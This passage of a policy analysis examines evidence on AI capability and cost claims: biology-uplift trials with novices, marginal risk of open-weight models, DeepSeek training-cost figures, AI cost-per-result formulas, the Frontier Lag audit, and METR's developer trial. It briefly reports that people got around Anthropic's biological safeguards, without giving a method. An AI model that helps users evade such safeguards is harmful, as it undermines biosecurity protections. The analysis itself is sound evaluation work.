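In early 2026, two preprints finally measured uplift for novices at some scale, and they seemed to disagree. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and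 OpenAI, with the models' biological safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Over eight weeks, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without any instructions from the staff. The researchers who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. They had registered their main outcome in advance, which was completion of three core tasks. (They lowered the pass mark for one task after the study, but before they knew which results came from which group.)

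Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

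The partial results looked better for AI. People with AI succeeded at growing cells more often than people without it (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

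A ratio of 1.4 would produce very different absolute gains on different tasks. It would add about 22 percentage points to the completion rate for a task that 55% of novices complete unaided, but less than three points for the full set of core tasks.

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, tested biology work that people can do at a computer. Novices tackled eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, using either AI or only the internet. The researchers wrote in their abstract that those with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, a difference of 12 percentage points or a ratio of about 3.4. Multiplying accuracy by the odds ratio can give impossible results, since a control group's 30% would become 125%.

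| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices, of whom 47 had a science or engineering background and could program |
| Work | Five hands-on laboratory tasks | Eight sets of questions and computing problems |
| Without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| With AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Just over 17% accuracy |
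| Difference | −1.4 points | About +12 points |
| Ratio | 0.79 | About 3.4 |

The computer-based result is large, but six of its eight question sets were answered by only ten of the participants, none of whom had a science background. These six sets were the written questions, which the ten answered by alternating between working with and without AI. Most of them were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it may also have given them little reason to struggle through a hard question without AI.

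Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. On the virology test, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%, so both groups got most of the questions wrong. The novices may have had more time than the experts, because the study allowed up to 13 hours for its most involved tasks.

The exception among the eight sets was a long virology design problem, on which novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both groups had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the problem therefore tested how well people read the right source rather than whether they could find it, although a missing instruction and some refusals by the models also affected the results. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other sets came from finding information, and it would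 shrink for anyone who already had the right papers.

The abstract's claim about safeguards should also be read with care. It says that most participants (89.6%) "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. The results section says they gave no indication of difficulty, a group that could include people who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

### How both results can be right

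Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the gap comes from differences in the work rather than in the models. Hong and colleagues' participants had to handle equipment, keep cells healthy and recover from mistakes over days or weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Models also often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and a novice could not easily spot the error.

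A big improvement in knowledge can make little visible difference to a long project. Suppose that a project needs a good plan and then three practical steps, and that a novice completes each practical step half the time. If AI raises the chance of a good plan from 20% to 60%, it triples the chance of finishing the project, from 2.5% to 7.5%. But in a study of 77 people with AI and 77 without, about six and two people would finish, respectively, and a statistical test could not distinguish that difference from chance.

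By the same arithmetic, the laboratory trial doesn't establish that AI is safe. Before the study, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, such as AI enabling half of all novices to finish.

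Sceptics of AI risk still have good reason to cite the trial. One of its senior authors writes in a note for METR that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and that several lowered their estimates of current risk. The trial also gave the first solid figure for what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed widely about. That figure, however, comes from an equipped laboratory, where nobody had to obtain materials or hide their work.

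The result applies to mid-2025 models and to people with four hours of training in how to use them. GPT-5 was released with about two weeks of the trial left, and according to the METR note, four frontier models were released while the study was running. As of December 2026, the trial is more than a year old. Newer models may give fewer wrong instructions, and users may get better at questioning them. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. But nobody can assume that uplift in the laboratory has grown as fast as benchmark scores, because high scores did not predict the trial's result.

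More trials are affordable. The METR note puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Its author proposes at least two trials a year, each covering several models, and thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

Checking synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them is worthwhile at almost any level of uplift from AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, lists uplift as a matter for Congress but doesn't estimate its size. It also describes a new White House policy that will require recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check both the customer and the order. The policy places its duties on suppliers and buyers, not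 necessarily on AI developers. Soice and colleagues recommended such checks in 2023 and noted that experts had known of their importance since 2006.

### Does expert uplift matter more?

Some researchers think that studies should test trained biologists rather than novices. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that the novices lacked, can tell when a model is wrong, and knows what to ask next. If AI is best at supplying knowledge, it may help a biologist more than a novice. Pannu raises a related concern that specialised biological AI models, which developers build for scientists, could one day help to design something worse than any natural virus.

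The case for studying novices is that there are far more of them, and that experts have less to gain because their baseline without AI is already high. Which group matters more depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose that 1,000 hostile novices each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and ten hostile experts each have a 1-in-20 chance. If AI doubles everyone's chances, it adds 0.1 expected successes among the novices and 0.5 among the experts. If there were 10,000 hostile novices, it would add 1 expected success among them, which is more than it adds among the experts.

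The objection is strong enough that officials should not assume that a null result for novices applies to experts. As the METR note explains, trials with experts will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work could be dangerous. Real-world use provides only hints so far. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some people had got around its biological safeguards. They were working scientists, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

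### Marginal risk and open weights

Policymakers can apply a counterfactual baseline to their own decisions as well as to experiments. In 2024, the US government had to decide whether to restrict models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. People might learn how to do something dangerous from an open model, but restricting it would achieve little if they could learn it just as well from a search engine or a closed model.

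Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a preprint that a machine-learning conference later accepted. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond existing technology, including closed models and internet search. An analyst first describes the threat, the risk that already exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, judges how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not measured marginal risk. The MIT exercise has the same flaw, because it had no group without chatbots.

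The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took up the idea in its July 2024 report on open weights, which cites the paper and organises its analysis around marginal risks and benefits. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

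This link is stronger than any in the story of the MIT exercise. The NTIA gave marginal risk as a reason for its conclusion, so its use of the framework counts as "relied on". But the report doesn't show that the preprint was "decisive". The NTIA might have reached the same conclusion without it, since many of the same researchers had made the argument in a December 2023 policy brief and other commenters also opposed restrictions.

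CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly stresses in an explainer that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. That is a sound reason to insist on a baseline, but "possible" could mean that one person in ten would succeed, or one in a million. Estimates of marginal risk also depend on which baseline the analyst chooses. Suppose that ten successive open models each raise a hostile user's chance of success by 10% compared with the model before. Each release looks harmless compared with the last, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. A regulator should therefore compare a new model both with what is already available and with a fixed point, such as what people could do before chatbots.

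The internet-only baseline is getting harder to observe. Both 2026 studies had to block or avoid the AI summaries that search engines now show, so few people still use the internet the way the "internet only" group does. This is still the right baseline for measuring AI's overall effect, but for a decision about one more model, the comparison group should have access to the models people already use.

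### Questions about baselines

When someone claims that AI beats people, an official should ask who the people were and whether they are the ones who would do the work in question. The official should also ask whether they had the same questions, tools and time as the model, and whether they had any reason to try hard. The official should ask for both scores as well, because a model can do better than 94% of experts and still get most of the answers wrong.

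When someone claims that AI makes people more capable, the first thing to look for is a comparison group without AI. If there is one, policymakers need to know what that group could use, whether people were assigned to it at random, and the success rate and number of successes in each group. If the claim is a multiple, they need to know whether it is a ratio of success rates or an odds ratio. They also need to know whether people did the dangerous or useful task or only answered questions about it.

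A study claiming that AI makes no difference should also state the smallest effect it would probably have detected. In RAND's planning exercise, that effect was nearly two standard deviations. The 2025 laboratory trial had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing even a tripling of the odds.

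## Cost comparisons

A claim that an AI system is cheap needs a baseline as much as a claim that it is dangerous, and the costs being compared have to cover the same things. The well-known figure of $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for training a model often appeared beside American figures that covered much more. Claims that AI does office work or diagnoses patients more cheaply than people also often leave out the cost of checking the results and redoing the failures.

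### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a preprint, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company measured the computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour of running a GPU, the kind of chip that performs most of the computation in AI training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
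|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Right after the total, DeepSeek wrote that the figure covers only "the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (trial runs that change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes). The total also leaves out salaries and data. Post-training used one of the company's R1 reasoning models, but the table has no line for building that model. These limits do not appear in the abstract, which gives a total of only 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training".

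The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated about 2.5 million from the model's size and training data. But its dollar estimate was $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's, mostly because it assumed cheaper computing. The hours are therefore a better basis for comparison than the dollars.

A fair comparison uses the final training run of each model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 this way with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek. The efficiency gain is impressive, but it is much smaller than the gap between $5 million and the hundreds of millions that commentators attributed to American companies.

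Some later papers repeated the dollar figure without stating its limits. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, contrasts V3's $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to build their own model, lists $5.576 million as V3's cost in a table of training efforts. A ministry that used this figure as its budget could pay for one successful training run, but not for the research and experiments needed to prepare for it.

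DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the computing used for research, including failed experiments. A competent team that copied DeepSeek's published methods and model would avoid many of those experiments, so the figure is closer to that team's true computing cost than to DeepSeek's.

### The figure in the export-control debate

The $5 million figure got wide attention only after DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's market value soon fell by more than $600 billion in one day. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some commentators argued that the low cost proved the controls had failed. Others concluded that leading AI no longer needed huge numbers of chips.

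Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reproduced DeepSeek's cost figure in his written testimony for a House science subcommittee hearing on the company on 8 April 2025 (Allen, 2025, *DeepSeek*). He said that the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, and told the subcommittee that setting it against American companies' spending was not "an apples-to-apples fair comparison". He also made a small error in saying that the figure excluded post-training, which accounts for 5,000 of the hours.

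Allen saw some merit in the argument that the controls had failed, but for reasons unrelated to the $5.6 million. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall just within the original limits, and Chinese companies legally bought enormous numbers of them because the government didn't ban their sale to China until October 2023. He rejected the idea that leading AI no longer needs many chips.

He also cited an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers. This is 292 times the V3 figure, but it is no better a measure of V3's cost. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and the companies could also use the servers for other models, customers and financial trading. SemiAnalysis estimated that they had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, and the V3 training run used 4% of these for less than two months.

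The subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, responded to DeepSeek's cost claim by saying that a new Google model reportedly achieved 98% of R1's performance "for just 3% of the cost", according to the *Transcript* by Hendrix and Lennett (2025). The transcript calls the model "Gemini three", but he almost certainly meant Gemma 3, a small model that Google had released the month before. The 3% appears to come from Google's launch material, which showed Gemma 3 running on one chip and estimated that R1 needed 32. That ratio compares the hardware needed to run the models and does not measure what either company spent on development.

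Dollar costs are a poor measure of the effect of export controls, which limit access to chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The most useful number in the V3 report for this debate is therefore the 2,048 chips. Allen judged DeepSeek's models comparable to the best American ones of summer 2024, so a country with a few thousand older chips could apparently train a model about half a year behind the leaders. Controls could still have had an effect, because a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

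The hearing produced no move to abandon the controls. CyberScoop reported that several witnesses advised the government to keep adding restrictions. That month, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended stronger controls in its report on DeepSeek, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Witnesses and legislators cited DeepSeek's costs, but these records don't show that the $5.576 million figure changed an export rule.

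### R1's $294,000 and four kinds of cost

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, which put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, calculated as before by pricing GPU-hours (147,000 of them) at $2 each. That figure covers only the further training that turned the base version of V3 into R1. Adding V3's published training cost brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the research behind both models. Even though the paper had been peer-reviewed, headlines reported that R1 had cost less than $300,000.

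Neither figure belongs beside an American company's annual budget, which pays for staff, failed experiments, data centres and the computing that customers use. At least four amounts can pass for "the cost" of a model:

| Kind of cost | Figure for DeepSeek | What it can help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips for the final run | $5.576 million for V3, plus $294,000 for R1 | How efficient the training method is |
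| Research before that run | Unpublished | What a new developer should budget |
| Hardware owned | $1.63 billion, estimated by SemiAnalysis and cited by Allen | How many models and users a company can support |
| Price to users | $0.14 per million input tokens for V4-Flash in August 2026 | What a customer will pay today |

The low price reported in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) does not show what it costs DeepSeek to answer a question. In a November report written with the Select Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that leading Chinese developers were running at heavy losses, supported by state investors and subsidised computing. The committees want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the subsidies. Still, a buyer should ask whether a price below cost will last. The Homeland Security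 Committee also found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

### OpenAI's hundredfold saving

Most public agencies will buy AI rather than train it, so they need to know what a finished piece of work costs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models and several competitors on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compared the models' output with a professional's without knowing which was which.

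When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. It compared the models' response time and token price with the experts' working hours and wages. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that its figures left out the oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace would need.

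GDPval's abstract describes the potential for models to save time and money "when paired with human oversight", and the paper estimates how that oversight affects the savings. An expert took nearly seven hours to do an average task, at a cost of about $361, while checking a model's attempt took a little under two hours and cost about $86. GPT-5's work was as good as the expert's about 39% of the time. If the expert tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and redoes the task when the result is not good enough, the cost falls by about 15% and the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast.

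Those savings are for a model from August 2025, and newer ones succeed more often. If the success rate rose to 80% and the cost of checking stayed the same, the saving would be 56%, which is worthwhile but far below the 99% that "100 times cheaper" implies.

### Cost per accepted result

Cost per accepted result is the full cost of one usable output, including checking, failures and rework. When a person redoes each failure from the beginning, it is

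C = a + r + (1 − p)h

where a is the cost of running the AI, r is the cost of reviewing its output, p is the chance that the output is good enough, and h is the cost of having a person do the whole task. Everyone pays for the AI and the review, but only the failures, a share of 1 − p, also incur the human cost.

Suppose a government office pays an analyst $400 to write a briefing. An AI system can draft it for $4, a senior colleague needs $80 worth of time to check it, and half the drafts are good enough. The office then pays

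$4 + $80 + (0.5 × $400) = $284

for each accepted briefing, a saving of 29%. A salesman who compared only the $4 and the $400 would promise 99%.

The saving depends mainly on the success rate and the cost of review:

| Success rate | Saving if review costs $80 | Saving if review costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 19% |
| 50% | 29% | 44% |
| 75% | 54% | 69% |
| 90% | 69% | 84% |
| 100% | 79% | 94% |

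With $80 reviews, the office loses money if fewer than 21% of drafts succeed, because (a + r)/h is 84/400. Making the AI free would reduce the cost per briefing only from $284 to $280. Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% would save $40 per briefing, as would halving the review time.

The formula overstates the cost if a colleague can repair a bad draft instead of starting again. If repairs cost half as much as a new briefing, the total falls to $184. Running the AI again instead would have an expected cost of (a + r)/p, or $168, if the attempts were independent. But METR found that models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so the true cost would be higher.

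This estimate is too optimistic if reviewers miss mistakes. Suppose they approve one bad draft in ten, and each one later costs the office $5,000. If 50 of 100 drafts are bad, five get through and cost $25,000, or $250 per briefing. Adding that to the estimate and subtracting $20 per briefing for the rewrites that never happen gives a total of $514, which is more than the analyst alone costs. The analyst also makes mistakes, so a fair trial has to count the damage from both the analyst's work and the reviewed drafts. Some uses also need a higher success rate than average savings would suggest, for the reasons given in the discussion of time horizons.

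### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The cost of review is especially hard to estimate in medicine, where it may take weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint from Microsoft, turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and provides information from it on request.

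Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors who debate the diagnosis and consider the price of each test. The researchers compared it with 21 practising physicians and with OpenAI's o3 model without the panel.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | about $2,960 |
| o3 alone | 79% | about $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cost-conscious setting | 80% | about $2,400 |
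| MAI-DxO with o3, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | about $7,200 |

In the cost-conscious setting, the system was four times as accurate as the physicians and about 20% cheaper. The most accurate setting reached 85.5% accuracy but cost more than twice as much as the physicians. A briefing that combined the 85.5% accuracy with the 20% saving would therefore wrongly present results from two settings as one.

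"Cost" here means the estimated US price of the visits and tests that each side ordered. It excludes computing, any doctor who supervises the system, and the consequences of a wrong or late diagnosis. The simulation had to generate plausible results for tests the original doctors never ordered. These figures are useful for comparing different systems' costs on the same cases, but a hospital could not use them to set a budget.

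The physicians were generalists, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, AI tools or other medical references. Their usual references and referrals could have made them more accurate and either raised or lowered their costs, since checking a reference book might have prevented a needless scan, while a specialist might have ordered an expensive one. The journal chooses these cases because they are instructive and difficult, so they don't show whether the system would order needless tests for the many patients with ordinary complaints.

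The o3 result is more robust because it does not rely on a comparison with people. With the same model and the same cases, the panel method cut spending by about 70% with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that an AI system's design can affect its running costs as much as the choice of model.

### How the US government compared DeepSeek's costs

Two models can be compared on cost only if they do the work equally well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, has twice tried to make such a comparison for DeepSeek and reached opposite results.

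In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". It based this on one US model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. That result supports a claim about those two models, but the announcement generalized it to DeepSeek models and their US counterparts.

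In the newest evaluation of a DeepSeek model, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and reported the results in May. To choose a US model for comparison, the evaluators excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Its overall capability rating was 749, close to V4 Pro's 800. The evaluators then calculated the cost of running each model on the problems that both had solved.

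V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive depending on the task, which a single average would hide. CAISI excluded two of its nine benchmarks from the comparison, one because its scoring did not suit the method and the other because of a technical fault.

Token prices help explain the spread. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, compared with $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini. But V4 Pro was cheaper for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and much cheaper for input that it had recently processed and stored ($0.0145 against $0.075). At these prices, reading a 50,000-token document once and writing a 2,000-token summary costs 9.4 cents with V4 Pro and 4.7 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A long programming task with 50,000 tokens of new input, 900,000 of stored input and 20,000 of output costs 17 cents with V4 Pro and 19.5 cents with GPT-5.4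 mini. Models also differ in how many tokens they use, which is why CAISI measured the cost of whole tasks.

A cost comparison depends on which rival model is chosen. By DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI used some non-public tests and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A buyer who accepted DeepSeek's view would compare its prices with those of much more expensive models. The UK's AI Security Institute made such a comparison on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, tasks that the compared models all solved reliably cost between $12.50 and $15 with two Claude Opus models, about fifty times the 28 cents they cost with V4 Pro.

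Both comparisons are legitimate. The British one is relevant to attackers, who care how cheaply they can do the tasks that V4 Pro can handle. But counting only the tasks that both models solve leaves out the tasks that only the stronger model can do and the cost of the weaker model's failed attempts. On CAISI's main cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the problems and V4 Pro about 32%. CAISI's own cost comparison is less affected because its two models had similar scores.

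CAISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro itself on rented chips. A US agency might also have to run the model itself. Representative Brian Babin told the April 2025 hearing that NASA and the Navy, among others, had banned DeepSeek from federal devices. The agency would then pay for chips and engineers, and its cost per task would depend on how heavily it used them.

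### How soon a cost claim expires

The two CAISI findings were seven months apart, and both could be right for their dates. An official who quoted the 35% in June 2026 would have had the direction wrong for most of the newer benchmarks. No later update is available from the same source. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, covers another Chinese model but has no section on cost. (CAISI has since become CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

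By August, DeepSeek had officially released V4-Flash, a much cheaper model than V4 Pro. AsiaOne reported an estimate by the research firm Artificial Analysis that V4-Flash cost three cents per benchmark test, compared with $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ratio of about 100. The two models did not perform equally, as Fable 5 scored at least nine points higher on the firm's 100-point index. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 as its best public model, and few buyers now have to choose between the two.

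For the $400 briefing, even a hundredfold difference in AI prices would hardly matter. The more expensive model costs $3.12 more per attempt, and raising the success rate by 0.8 percentage points would cover the difference, since 0.8% of $400 is $3.20. The cheaper model would be the clear choice for sorting a million routine messages that a clerk could handle for 50 cents each, because the extra $3.12 is more than six times what the clerk costs per message. Falling prices therefore quickly change the case for using AI in bulk work, while the case for using it in work that needs expert review changes only as success rates rise or checking gets cheaper.

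### What to ask about a cost figure

Anyone who quotes the cost of developing a model should be able to say whether the figure covers one training run, the research behind it, the hardware or the whole company, and whether the figure it is being compared with covers the same. It also helps to ask for the number and type of chips and the hours they ran, because those don't depend on an assumed rental price.

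For a claim that AI does some piece of work more cheaply, the useful questions are more practical:

- What did the AI's side of the comparison leave out? Review, rework, integration and errors that slip through are the usual omissions.
- What share of the outputs did a qualified person accept, and how long did checking take, including the time spent on rejected work?
- Did the low cost and the high accuracy come from the same system in the same setting?
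- Which rival did the comparison use, and who decided that it performed equally well?
- Is the price what this buyer would pay, given its own security rules and mix of tasks?
- On what date did the price apply, and would the decision change if it halved or doubled?

An agency can answer the second question with a small trial. It could give the AI system 50 real tasks and record the review time, the number of results it accepts and the cost of redoing the rest. The agency would then have its own values for every term in the formula. If it accepts 25 of the 50 results, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 36% to 64%. For the briefing, that means a saving of between 15% and 43%, a wide range that still rules out 99%.

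## Outdated models and claims about what AI cannot do

Capability claims go out of date quickly. A study may correctly report that one model failed at a task, but an official who repeats the finding two years later as a fact about AI may be wrong, even though nobody made anything up.

Suppose that in early 2025 a research team tests whether a chatbot can work out a family's entitlement to housing benefit. To save money, the team uses the small version of a mid-2024 model. It asks each question once, without giving the model a calculator or the regulations, and the model gets 55% right. The paper comes out in early 2026, and its abstract concludes that "AI" is not ready for benefits work. Late that year, an adviser copies the conclusion into a minister's briefing without the date. By then the model is more than two years old. It was never the best of its time, and it was tested without tools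 that any real office would supply. A current model with access to the regulations might get 95% right, or it might still fail.

Studies often use models that are more than a year old by the time of publication. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published between October 2025 and March 2026.

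### The Frontier Lag audit

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an index of academic work, for papers about language models published from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

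To compare models, the researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they calculated the gap in score between the best model it tested and the best model publicly available on the day of the test. For example, a paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) was the best available would have a gap of 7.9 points.

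| Measure | Result | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap to the best available model | 10.45 points | 12,668 |
| Growth of the gap | 4.07 points a year | 12,242 |
| Median gap where the paper states its test date | 3.52 points | 746 |
| Full-text papers that give a test date | 18.4% | 4,757 |
| Abstracts that generalize to "AI" | 52.5% | 18,565 |

The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so a gap of 10.45 points is about ten months of progress. But the size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. When a paper didn't state its test date, the researchers assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83.

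The 3.52-point figure does not depend on such a guess, but it comes from papers that are not typical. About 28% of the medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of the coding papers. An official who quotes the audit should therefore give both medians. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, because the gap was positive and growing under every assumed delay and on two other capability scales.

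Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The main model appears to be GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 include its name. Most of the others refer only to "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5, although some may have used a newer model. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the overall median to 9.01.

The 52.5% is also an estimate. Two people coded a sample of abstracts by hand, and the researchers used their labels to correct the DeepSeek model's errors. Using only one coder's labels gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. Some of these generalizations may be justified, since the audit did not separate abstracts based on several leading models from those based on a single weak one. The worst combination of problems was fairly rare, since only 8.9% of papers that should have had a human baseline tested a model at least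 12 points behind, used weak elicitation or reported it poorly, and made a general claim about AI without a human baseline.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any experiments, so they don't know which findings a better model would overturn. They also found no reliable difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far the tested models were behind the frontier. The audit therefore gives no reason to think that researchers who report failures choose older models. Still, failures reported for older models need retesting more than successes do, because a newer model can usually do what an older one did.

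### A reporting checklist

The audit comes with a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, how authors got access to it, the test dates and why they chose a cheaper or more expensive version. It also covers elicitation, including tools, prompts, the number of runs and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. In reasoning mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on models with such a mode stated whether it was on.

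Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject any paper that omits any of three items: the model version, the reasoning setting, and whether the claim is about the best available AI or a particular class of product. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to most papers. Their separate specification instead requires the version and the test date, and they acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules. Policymakers should require the test date, because without it nobody can tell which better models the researchers could have tested.

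### METR's trial with software developers

METR's best-known result about AI's limits comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

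Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to other settings or to future models, and they mention small new projects and unfamiliar code as cases where AI might help a lot.

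METR expected readers to ignore that warning. METR (2025) explains that it considered emphasizing the developers' misjudgment, which it thought was the more robust finding, instead of the slowdown. It kept the slowdown in the headline because the effect was real and measured, and it tried to fit the necessary context into the main chart's title.

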